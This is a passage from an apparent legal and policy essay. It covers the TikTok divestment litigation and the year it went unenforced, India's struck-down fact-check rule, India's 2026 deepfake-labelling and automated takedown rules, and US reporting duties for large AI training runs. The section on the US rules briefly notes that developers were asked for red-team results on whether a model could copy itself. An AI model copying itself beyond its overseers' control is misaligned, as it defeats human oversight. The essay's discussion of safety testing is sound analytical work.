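The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who owns a company. They considered the Act content-neutral. It applied to TikTok because of Chinese control, and TikTok could not escape it by showing different videos. The justices therefore used intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

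The Court accepted the government's interest in preventing China from collecting the personal data of 170 million users. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. The justices said they owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that even if China had never used TikTok in this way, it was reasonable to infer from substantial evidence that it might. The Act also passed the second half of the test because it banned the app only for as long as China controlled it. TikTok proposed milder measures, including the security agreement it had drafted, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

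The government's second reason was to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw. This was harder to defend as content-neutral, and the Court avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the Act over the data concern alone. The Court noted that the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data and that no legislator disputed the risk. The justices also said they were especially wary of picking apart the motives behind a law with such strong support from both parties.

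No justice dissented. Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied. Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the Act content-neutral, but he thought it served a compelling interest. He also gave weight to the years officials had spent exploring alternatives, and complained that the Court had only two weeks to resolve the case.

The emergency route would have been much faster than legislation, but the 2020 bans never took effect. The WeChat ban was due to start 45 days after Trump signed the order, while the statutory ban on TikTok started 312 days after the House first voted, including the 270 days allowed for a sale. TikTok did not face a binding restriction until almost four and a half years after the first order.

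### A year without enforcement

The restriction barely took effect. Biden, who was leaving office the day after the deadline, said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). TikTok went dark in the United States and came back almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump had changed his mind about the app since 2020. Before taking office he asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *TikTok v. Garland*), and on his first day back he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it until 5 April.

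Trump then extended the delay to 19 June, 17 September and 16 December. A fifth order, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) of 25 September, added another 120 days, which took the total to just over a year. The Act's single extension could not have lasted beyond 19 April 2025, so from then on Trump relied on his control over enforcement.

Prosecutors always have some discretion over which cases to bring, but Trump went further than declining to prosecute. He told the attorney general to write to the companies that carried TikTok and assure them that they had not violated the Act. He also promised that the Justice Department would never penalise them for what they did during the delay, and instructed it to resist any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the Act themselves. Such a policy is hard to challenge in court, because the delay benefited the companies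 subject to the ban rather than injuring them. But their protection was less secure than a change in the law would have been, because a later president could revoke the order.

The September order also approved a sale. A new American joint venture would run TikTok in the United States, with ByteDance and its affiliates holding less than 20 per cent. The venture would control the algorithm, and American security partners would oversee its retraining. Trump found that the sale was a qualified divestiture, a decision the Act left to him. The parties signed the deal in December 2025, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025), and completed it in January 2026. The technology company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake led the buyers. In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices, according to The Straits Times'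 *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

Congress therefore got a sale about a year late, on terms the president negotiated and certified himself. The statute depended on the executive to enforce it, and a president suspended it for a year about as easily as Biden had revoked the 2020 orders.

### What else changed between 2020 and 2024

The statute avoided the IEEPA problems that blocked the TikTok orders because Congress wrote it. IEEPA's exceptions limit what a president may do with power delegated by Congress, but they do not stop Congress from passing another law. Better evidence would not have fixed the orders' conflict with those exceptions. The rule against arbitrary decisions that Nichols applied also binds agencies but not Congress.

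The First Amendment binds both Congress and the executive, so the comparison between the order and the statute is much less clear here. Beeler found that the WeChat ban raised serious questions even under intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court later used. She objected that the government had little evidence about the app itself, that it had passed over milder options, and that many users had no substitute. By 2024 the government could point to years of investigation and a failed negotiation, and the new law let TikTok stay if ByteDance sold it. An agency could have presented the same record and offered the same option to sell. Much of the record that persuaded the Court came from the executive, whose officials had conducted the talks and raised many of the concerns described in the House report.

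Passing the law through Congress probably still helped it survive in court. Beetlestone had held it against the government that the threat was hypothetical, while the Supreme Court accepted a prediction about what China might do. Judges also defer to the executive on national security, as Nichols acknowledged, but he could not defer to reasoning that the Commerce Department had never done. The 2020 rulings were also quick, provisional decisions by three trial judges, and higher courts might have reversed them. No court has ruled on a statute aimed at WeChat, whose users had the strongest free-speech case.

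A president may have had the power to force a sale without a new statute. Trump's order of 14 August 2020 required ByteDance to sell under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president undo foreign takeovers that threaten national security. IEEPA's exceptions do not limit that power. ByteDance challenged the order, but the appeals court put the case on hold in February 2021 so that the two sides could negotiate, and no court decided whether the order was constitutional. It was still in force in September 2025, when Trump amended it to fit the joint venture.

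## India's government fact-check rule, struck down in 2024

India's fact-check rule was an ordinary delegated rule, unlike the measures that courts rejected in Thailand, Brazil, Pakistan, France and the United States, which all rested on a claim of emergency. In April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology added a few lines to its existing regulations for online platforms. The amendment meant that platforms risked losing their legal protection if they left up posts about the central government that a government unit had labelled "fake or false or misleading". The Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024, before the unit had labelled anything under it.

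### How the rule used safe harbour

The government made the rule under the Information Technology Act 2000. Section 79 gives intermediaries, including social networks, a safe harbour from liability for what their users post, but only if they observe "due diligence" and follow "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including rules that set these guidelines, and requires it to lay the rules before both houses of Parliament.

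Parliament set tighter limits on the government's power to block content. Under section 69A, officials can order an intermediary to block material only on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. They must record their reasons in writing and follow a procedure set out in rules from 2009. An intermediary that disobeys commits an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison.

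The ministry used section 79 instead. Its 2021 rules required platforms, as part of due diligence, to tell users not to post certain kinds of content, from pornography to copyright infringement. In October 2022 the ministry also required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep such content off their services. The list already included patently false information that a user communicated "knowingly and intentionally". The amendment of 6 April 2023 added anything "in respect of any business of the Central Government" that the government's fact-check unit identified as fake, false or misleading. Under rule 7, an intermediary that broke the rules lost its safe harbour and could face punishment under any applicable law.

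If a newspaper posted a report that a ministry had missed a vaccination target, and the unit called the report misleading, a platform that left the post up might have to answer for it in court without special protection. The rule did not punish the newspaper or directly order the platform to delete the post. Solicitor-General Tushar Mehta, arguing for the government, called this legal exposure a modest consequence because the platform could still defend itself in court. The challengers replied that no platform would take that risk for somebody else's post, which they thought also explained why no platform had sued.

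All the challengers were users. Kunal Kamra, a political satirist, filed the first petition, and associations of editors and magazines filed others. They feared that the government would use the unit to suppress criticism. A comment on Verfassungsblog in October 2024 compared the arrangement to a "Ministry of Truth".

The government had a real problem to solve. Patel (2024) began his opinion in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters* by acknowledging how convincingly people could now fake a politician's voice or put an actor's face on another body. Mehta said that platforms had asked the government to intervene, and that the rule covered only government business, not everything a politician might say. But the government's Press Information Bureau was already active on social media and could correct false claims there, and the amendment went further by giving the government's corrections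 legal consequences.

### From the first petition to the formal order

Kamra went to court on 10 April 2023, four days after the ministry issued the amendment. The rule could not operate until the government designated a fact-check unit. On 27 April the government's lawyers promised not to designate one before 5 July, and they extended the promise 11 times, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024). The promise protected the challengers much as interim relief would have, but without a ruling on whether they deserved it.

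The two judges who heard the case disagreed. On 31 January 2024 Justice Gautam Patel held the amendment unconstitutional, while Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it after reading several limits into it. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, had to break the tie. On 11 March he refused to keep the unit on hold in the meantime. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, he thought designating the unit would not create an "irreversible situation", because anything it did would depend on whether the rule was valid.

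On 20 March, with a general election approaching, the government designated the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit under the rule. The Supreme Court suspended the designation the next day. Its three judges gave no view on whether the rule was lawful, but said the challenge raised "serious constitutional questions" about free speech. Mehta told them that the government had begun designating the unit much earlier. Even so, without the stay the unit could have operated throughout the election campaign.

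Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. The petitions then had to return to a two-judge bench, which would decide them according to the majority view. That bench formally struck down the amendment on 26 September, according to *Bombay High Court decision on fact-checking rule and its implications* (2024), a briefing by the law firm JSA.

### Free speech and *Shreya Singhal*

Article 19 of India's constitution protects freedom of speech and lets the state restrict it by law on eight grounds: the country's sovereignty and unity, its security, its relations with friendly countries, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. Falsehood is not one of these grounds, so Patel held that the government could not suppress a statement merely because it was untrue.

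Mehta argued that the rule served free speech because citizens had a right to accurate information. Patel answered that the constitution contained no "right to the truth", and Chandurkar, the third judge, agreed in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra Versus Union of India* (2024). The precedents Mehta cited concerned the public's right to know what the government was doing and did not support a power to restrict what the public said about it. Chandurkar also relied on *Kaushal Kishor*, a 2023 decision where the Supreme Court held that nobody could add to the eight grounds by appealing to a competing right.

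The most important precedent was *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), which concerned the same Act. The Supreme Court struck down section 66A, which punished sending "grossly offensive" messages, or false ones meant to cause annoyance, with up to three years in prison. The Court held that a restriction worded broadly enough to reach speech outside the eight grounds was void, and it refused to save the section by reading those grounds into it. It upheld sections 69A and 79, but limited one clause of section 79 to material within the eight grounds. Under that clause, a platform loses its safe harbour if it ignores a government notice about unlawful material.

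Gokhale built her opinion on this last point, reasoning that if a platform could lose its safe harbour only over content within the eight grounds, the unit's label could not endanger any protected speech. This reading is ingenious, but it would leave the rule with little effect. A misleading post about a vaccination target does not ordinarily threaten public order or foreign relations, and the Act already provided for removing posts that did. Rule 7 also contained no such limit. Patel and Chandurkar read *Shreya Singhal* more naturally, since the fact-check rule, like section 66A, reached far beyond the eight grounds.

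Mehta argued that the precedent did not apply because section 66A created a crime, while the fact-check rule put nobody's liberty at risk. That difference might justify more tolerance for vague wording, but it does not exempt the rule from the eight grounds, which the Supreme Court had enforced in 1961 against a law on newspapers' prices and page counts.

Because this reason for striking down the rule came from the constitution, an act of Parliament in the same words would probably have failed too, as the challengers argued. The case is therefore weaker support for choosing legislation over executive rules than the contrast between the two attempts to ban TikTok. The reasoning also raises doubts about an older part of the same rule, which nobody had challenged. That part covers patently false information that users spread knowingly, and the eight grounds do not mention deliberate falsehood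 either.

### Beyond the enabling act

All three judges also considered whether the rule was ultra vires, or beyond the government's legal powers. Patel held that the power to issue "guidelines" for intermediaries did not include creating a body to decide what was true about the government. In his view this was new substantive law, which only Parliament could make. Chandurkar agreed, and added that the government had not shown it had laid the amendment before Parliament, as section 87 required.

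Gokhale thought the rule fell within the Act because it set guidelines under section 79 and helped carry out section 69A. If a platform chose to block a post, it would have to follow the existing blocking procedure. Section 79 gives her view some support, since it puts no express limit on what the guidelines may contain. The ministry had relied on the same power for the rest of its content list.

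The comparison with section 69A seems to me to count heavily against the rule, however.

Parliament had already said when the government could have content blocked and what steps it had to take. The fact-check rule would have produced much the same result without written reasons and on grounds Parliament had never approved. The government's failure to table the text in Parliament was a smaller fault, which it could presumably have fixed later.

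### Equality, trade and fair procedure

Article 14 of the constitution, which guarantees equality, lets the law treat groups differently only for a good reason. Patel saw no good reason to protect the central government, and nobody else, against false statements. The rule also let the unit label a post without giving notice, a hearing or reasons. Gokhale gave no opinion on either point. Chandurkar could decide only questions on which Patel and Gokhale had differed, so Patel's findings stood.

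They did differ over whether the government would be judging its own case. Gokhale thought it unfair to assume that officials would be biased just because the government had appointed them, and stressed that anyone aggrieved could go to court, which would have the final word. Yet she also wrote that the challengers' fears about the government's intentions were justified. Chandurkar replied that a later lawsuit was not an adequate safeguard when the government was itself the aggrieved party and had appointed the referee. His view is more realistic about how platforms behave. If a platform removed a satirist's joke during an election campaign, the satirist would gain little from winning a case a year later.

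Kamra and the editors also invoked the freedom to practise a profession, which article 19 protects separately. A newspaper could print a story about a ministry without a government fact-check, but the same story might disappear from social media. Patel and Chandurkar found no justification for this difference and held that it breached the freedom of trade and the guarantee of equality. Gokhale thought the wider reach of digital platforms justified stricter rules, according to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*. False posts can travel further than false newspaper stories, but the Supreme Court had already held that wider circulation does not reduce the right to speak.

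### Vague terms and missing limits

The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". Patel called the last term "entirely subjective", and Chandurkar agreed that the unit would have unguided discretion. Gokhale gave the words their dictionary meanings and took them to refer to deceitful, patently untrue information. She also left open whether the government would define them when it designated the unit, but the notice of 20 March 2024 only named the unit. Mehta had a better answer on "business of the Central Government", because rules from 1961 divide that business among the ministries, though a list of everything ministries do hardly narrows the phrase.

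The judges disagreed about whether the new part of the rule required intent. The older part applied only to users who spread falsehoods "knowingly and intentionally", and Gokhale read those words as applying to the new part too. Patel and Chandurkar held that the word "or" before the new part made it a separate clause. On their reading, a platform had to act on the unit's label even if the user had posted in good faith.

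Patel also held that the rule failed all five parts of the Supreme Court's proportionality test. Gokhale disagreed, mainly because she thought a platform could keep its safe harbour by leaving a post up with a disclaimer. That would have been a much milder measure, but the rule required platforms to make efforts "to not host" the content, and Chandurkar refused to rewrite the rule. He also refused to rely on Mehta's assurance that officials would leave satire and opinion alone, because *Shreya Singhal* had established that one government's promise does not bind the next.

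The judges had no evidence of how the rule worked in practice. Gokhale therefore considered the challenge premature, and she noted that no platform had complained of a chilling effect. Chandurkar thought the likely effect of such a vague rule was enough to count against it.

The ministry could have written Gokhale's limits into the rule. A version that covered only deliberate falsehoods within the eight grounds, and let platforms respond with a disclaimer, would have been much easier to defend. The ministry had more than 17 months to make these changes during the case, but the government left the text unchanged and asked the judges to read the limits into it.

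### The government's appeal

The government petitioned the Supreme Court on 24 December 2024. Agrawal reported in the Hindustan Times that the government argued the rule applied only to "intentional misinformation", which it said the constitution did not protect. This argument depends on Gokhale's reading of "knowingly and intentionally", which the majority had rejected.

The case then stalled for more than a year. When it came before the Court on 10 March 2026, Arvind Datar, a lawyer for the challengers, objected that the government had filed and refiled its papers late, and argued that newer rules had made the unit redundant. The Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* reports that the judges excused a 400-day delay. They agreed to hear the appeal but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment, so the government still could not use the unit to put platforms' safe harbour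 at risk.

The hearing gave both sides some encouragement. *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge* (Bawa, 2026) quotes Chief Justice Surya Kant asking how "dangerous" some platforms were and calling for clear guidelines. According to The Wire, when the government was asked who would decide what was fake, it replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake". That answer lends some support to Patel's complaint about unguided discretion. The judges also said they would lay down principles for curbing misinformation online, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. If they do, India's rules on online falsehood may come from a court instead of Parliament or the ministry.

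The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* reports that the appeal was still pending in July 2026 and that the government was asking the Court to hear it together with challenges to its Sahyog takedown portal. No platform had been required to comply with the amendment in the more than three years since the ministry issued it.

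## India's 2026 rules on AI-generated content

After losing the fact-check case in the Bombay High Court, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) kept adding to the same set of regulations. On 10 February 2026 it issued amendments on deepfakes and other AI-generated media, which took effect ten days later. Parliament passed no new statute. The ministry used its rule-making powers under the Information Technology Act 2000, and platforms that do not comply again risk losing safe harbour (Bar and Bench, 2026). The same notification requires platforms to remove unlawful content much faster, whether or not it is AI-generated, and requires the largest ones to search for copies of it automatically. These duties have had the largest measurable effect so far.

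### An advisory of doubtful force

The ministry first tried to control generative AI through a non-binding advisory, sent to platforms on 1 March 2024. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to warn users that the output might be wrong. Start-up founders protested, and a junior minister explained within days that the advisory was aimed only at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that kept the warnings but dropped the permission requirement.

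Nothing in the Act or the rules required a licence for an AI model, so the first version of the advisory may never have bound anyone. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) pointed out that no rule made safe harbour depend on obeying an advisory, and platforms could contest one or delay without consequence. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, those that complied did so to manage risk. The ministry corrected its mistake in two weeks, far faster than Parliament could have amended an act. But a developer that had postponed a launch in the meantime would have struggled to find anything for a court to annul.

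In a draft of 30 March 2026, the ministry proposed to settle the doubt in its own favour by requiring platforms to follow its written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice on due diligence or risk their safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the Act. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, replied in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that they were substantive and could erode due process. If the draft had been in force in March 2024, a platform could have argued that the permission requirement had no legal basis, but it would have risked its safe harbour in the meantime.

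The ministry gave the public 15 days to comment on the March draft and later extended the deadline to 7 May, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY proposes amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2026). In its consultation notice, MeitY (2026) promised not to disclose the comments to anyone at any stage. This may encourage candour, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the ministry answered the objections. American judges check this when they review an agency's rule.

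### What changed after the October 2025 draft

The rules on AI-generated media began as a draft in October 2025, and the ministry changed them significantly after receiving comments, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026). Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the final definition of the central term, "synthetically generated information". It covers audio, images and video that someone creates or alters by computer so that the result "appears to be real, authentic, or true". The content must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for the real thing. Examples include a cloned voice and a picture of a politician at a rally that never happened. The final definition excludes AI-written text, although the draft had referred to "information" in general.

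The final text also excludes routine editing such as colour correction, the good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials, and aids such as translation. The draft contained none of these exclusions, and JSA (2026) notes that people raised the risk of overreach during the consultation. The ministry also dropped an unpopular proposal that labels cover at least 10 per cent of an image or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. The final rules require only that labels be clear and prominent.

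These corrections are sensible, and the ministry completed the whole process in about four months, which is the kind of quick revision that supporters of executive rules hope for. But the public had no chance to comment on the shorter takedown deadlines, because the October draft did not contain them. Platforms then had ten days to comply (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026). On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, the ministry published *Corrigenda* (2026) to fix errors, including a reference to the code of criminal procedure that should have been to the penal code.

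### Labels, metadata and declarations

The labelling duties apply at two points. A company that offers a tool for making synthetic media must label what the tool produces and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier that traces the file back to the tool. It may not offer a way to remove the label or metadata, such as an option to export without metadata. It must also take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including sexual images of children, intimate images of people who have not consented, forged documents, and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

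The second set of duties applies to social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before such a platform publishes a video, it must ask the uploader whether the video is synthetic, use technical means to verify the answer, and label the video if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled or unlawful synthetic media has failed in its due diligence and may lose its safe harbour.

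The checks at upload matter because not every tool will comply. A fraudster can run an image generator on a private computer and lie in the declaration, which leaves the platform's detection software as the only safeguard. The rules require "reasonable and appropriate" measures, so a platform should not lose its protection every time it misses a fake. Freshfields notes that it is still unclear how much detection counts as reasonable.

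### Three hours, and every copy

The February amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. For complaints about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. In an FAQ, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* gives the example of a notice that arrives at 11 a.m., which a platform must obey by 2 p.m.

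Since 2021, Rule 4(4) had required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find certain content, including anything "exactly identical" to material they had already removed after an order or notice. Platforms must now use such tools and block what the tools find. The rule also calls for "appropriate human oversight" and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias.

MeitY justifies the amendments mainly by citing harms that AI has made easy to commit, including fraud by impersonation, fake intimate images, sexual images of children and misinformation that threatens public order. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, had told lawmakers that deepfakes and misinformation were "a very serious matter", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. The argument for speed is very good for intimate images,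 because thousands of people can see and save a fake nude picture within 36 hours, and no later court order can undo that. The duty to block copies also helps victims, who would otherwise have to report each new upload.

The three-hour limit and the duty to block copies also cover real photographs, news reports and jokes if an official has sent a notice calling them unlawful. The ministry could have limited both duties to fraud and sexual images, but it used rules about deepfakes to strengthen a general takedown system that was already in dispute.

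### Notices from the Sahyog portal

Until 2023, only courts and two ministries could order content removed, and only on narrow grounds. That year, the government let federal and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content that breached any law (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*). In 2024 it opened a website called Sahyog to pass these notices to platforms. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that this route would become "the primary censorship tool" because it was simpler and faster and lacked hearings, independent review or public disclosure (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2026).

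The government added some safeguards in an amendment that took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Digital India. A notice must now give reasons and come from a senior official, which in the police means at least a deputy inspector general. The police do not seem to have always followed these rules. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received two notices about his posts on X. He said they came from police inspectors, a much lower rank. When he asked senior officers in the two districts, they told him they knew nothing about the notices.

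Agencies used the portal to send platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82 per cent of them from state authorities, according to government figures cited in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). By comparison, The Wire (2026) reports just over 2,300 blocking orders between October 2024 and October 2025, though one order can list many addresses. It is hard to learn what these notices contain. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) describes an unanswered freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices and a set of questions to Delhi's police that only one station replied to.

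### From 41,357 restrictions to 5.44 million

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The new rule was in force for 131 days of that period. If nearly all the restrictions came during those days, Meta restricted about as many items per day as it had in the entire previous half-year.

Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to the number of legal requests. That is plausible, and it makes the total less alarming, because one fraudulent advertisement may account for thousands of copies. Indonesia, where Meta also blocks content automatically under local law, had 20.6 million restrictions in the same period, and Meta says over 20 million of them concerned gambling. But in explaining the Indian figure, Meta does not say what the posts contained,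 so the total cannot show whether the rule mostly stopped fraud or political speech. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the same half-year, its highest figure ever, but does not report on automated tools.

The individual cases are more worrying. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta hid a series of posts by members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. The posts included a birthday greeting between party workers, a wedding invitation handed to the party's leader Rahul Gandhi, and a tribute to his father. Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, adds that Meta blocked a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago and restored it the same day. In September and October, Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya. It also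 withheld posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, Rahul's mother and a former president of the party.

The Youth Congress suspects that Meta's software searches for Gandhi's name and face. A less sinister possibility is that the software compares pictures and ignores captions. If so, once an official had a post removed, the software would block every harmless post that used the same photograph. Either way, it would block more than "exactly identical" content. According to Sinha, Meta calls the system an unprecedented technical effort that it is still refining.

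It also encourages platforms to block too much. A platform may lose its safe harbour if it misses a copy, but the amendments expressly protect it when it removes content with automated tools to comply. Users might complain or leave over a wrongful removal, but the law imposes no similar penalty for one.

### The Karnataka ruling and the Supreme Court's stay

The social network X challenged the notices and the Sahyog portal in the Karnataka High Court and lost in September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitution's guarantee of free speech, which belongs to citizens. He also held that *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 precedent later used to strike down the fact-check rule, dealt with an older set of rules and did not settle the validity of the current ones. X appealed. In early 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra, who had won the fact-check case,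 and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed their own petitions in Bombay, and as Indian citizens they can rely on the free-speech guarantee.

The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over all these cases. It argued that the Karnataka and Bombay courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in opposite ways, which left platforms and users unsure of the law. The Tech Trace objects that the two courts were considering different clauses, one about what users may not post and the other about how platforms must remove it. The clauses do differ, but the disputes overlap a good deal, since in both the government used section 79 to bypass the blocking procedure in section 69A.

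On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India stayed four cases, two in each High Court, while it considered the request. The stay suspended the challenges but let the takedown system continue to operate. In the fact-check dispute in March 2024, the same court had suspended the government's unit and let the challenge proceed. After the 2026 stay, the Bombay judges adjourned their two petitions indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. Courts have also helped the portal grow. In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that the company join Sahyog, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported.

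### The challenges in Delhi

The Supreme Court's order did not cover Rule 4(4), and two challenges to that rule reached the Delhi High Court in November. The legal news site LiveLaw brought the first after Instagram blocked two of its short videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The High Court issued notice on 19 November, calling on the other side to respond, according to LiveLaw (2026).

Manu Jain, who runs the Youth Congress's social media, sued Meta and two ministries on 25 November, asking the court to strike down Rule 4(4). In his petition, he complains that Meta's notices mentioned only an automated system and "legal requirements", without identifying an order. A user who receives such a notice cannot tell which official to challenge, or whether any official was involved.

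Meta opposed the petition at a hearing on 3 December, arguing that Jain should first have gone to its own grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, had appeared for the challengers in the fact-check case. He said the dispute about the rule's validity was between the government and Jain (Biswas, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*, 2026). The court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027, shortly before state elections in which Facebook and Instagram will be important to the campaigns.

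### Which earlier objections apply

The labelling duties are easier to defend in court than the fact-check rule was, because a label leaves the post online and does not make an official the judge of what is true. Justice Gokhale tried to save the fact-check rule by interpreting it to allow a similar option. The ban on deceptive depictions is harder to defend, because falsehood is not among the constitution's eight grounds for restricting speech. The ministry can reply that the ban covers only synthetic media that another law already forbids, such as a fake video used for fraud.

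It is also unclear whether the Act reaches AI developers at all. Section 79 covers only other people's posts. If a court decided that a company's image generator had produced the content itself, the company would have no safe harbour for that content, so the rule's main threat, the loss of safe harbour, would not apply to it.

The takedown duties are more vulnerable, mainly to the argument that they are ultra vires. Sinha notes that the Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 because of its narrow grounds and its safeguards, including a chance for the speaker to be heard. Rule 3(1)(d), the basis for the notices, lets officials rely on any law and gives the speaker no hearing. Rule 4(4) goes further, since no official has looked at the copies. If the first notice was unlawful, the software may repeat the mistake thousands of times before a judge sees it. The Bombay judges' reasoning in the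 fact-check case would probably defeat both rules, while Nagaprasanna's would save at least Rule 3(1)(d).

Vagueness is a weaker objection here because "exactly identical" is far more precise than "misleading". A court could also accept everything the Youth Congress says about its posts and still conclude that Meta had misapplied a valid rule. It would then order Meta to repair its software and leave Rule 4(4) in place. To win more than that, the challengers need to show that the rule's short deadline and one-sided penalties cause the excessive blocking. Proportionality may be a better argument, since the ministry could have limited automatic blocking to sexual images and fraud, or required platforms to show users the original notice, without giving up much of what it said it wanted.

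Complaints about procedure are unlikely to succeed on their own, because the Indian Act does not require the ministry to consult anyone before it makes these rules. An American court might well void a three-hour deadline that the agency had left out of its draft. The ministry must still lay the rules before Parliament, and it did not show that it had done so with the fact-check rule.

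## US federal AI rules made under older statutes, 2023 to 2025

Like India's ministry, which based its AI rules on an act from 2000, the Biden administration relied on older statutes. It used the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 to make AI developers report large training runs, and export-control law to restrict trade in AI chips and model weights. President Trump ended both measures before any court ruled on them. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was changing the tests that such rules have to pass, so either measure, if revived, would be harder to defend than the Biden administration had reason to expect in 2023.

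### Reports on large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages directed federal agencies to write guidelines or carry out studies, but section 4.2 imposed duties on private companies that developed "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

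A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations over the whole training run, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

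The DPA, a Cold War-era law, gives the president powers to make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. One provision lets him obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the country's industrial base. The words "or otherwise" meant that the government could collect information without first writing a regulation, which saved a lot of time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order.

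BIS did not propose the permanent rule until 11 September 2024, 317 days after the order, and took comments for a month. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports in a row with nothing new. BIS also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

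BIS needed to show that the rule concerned the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already relied on AI and would need the new models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know, BIS said, how many companies were building the models, whether they were reliable, and whether hackers could steal or disable them. Collecting that information is close to an ordinary industrial survey. The argument is weaker for some of the other information BIS wanted, such as test results on whether a model could copy itself, because collecting it looks more like safety regulation. But the rule would have had a decent chance in court, because the statute's wording is broad, BIS promised to keep the reports confidential, and no company needed permission to train a model.

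The order relied on a different statute for cloud computing, IEEPA, the emergency law that had been used unsuccessfully against TikTok. It invoked the national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking, and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' servers.

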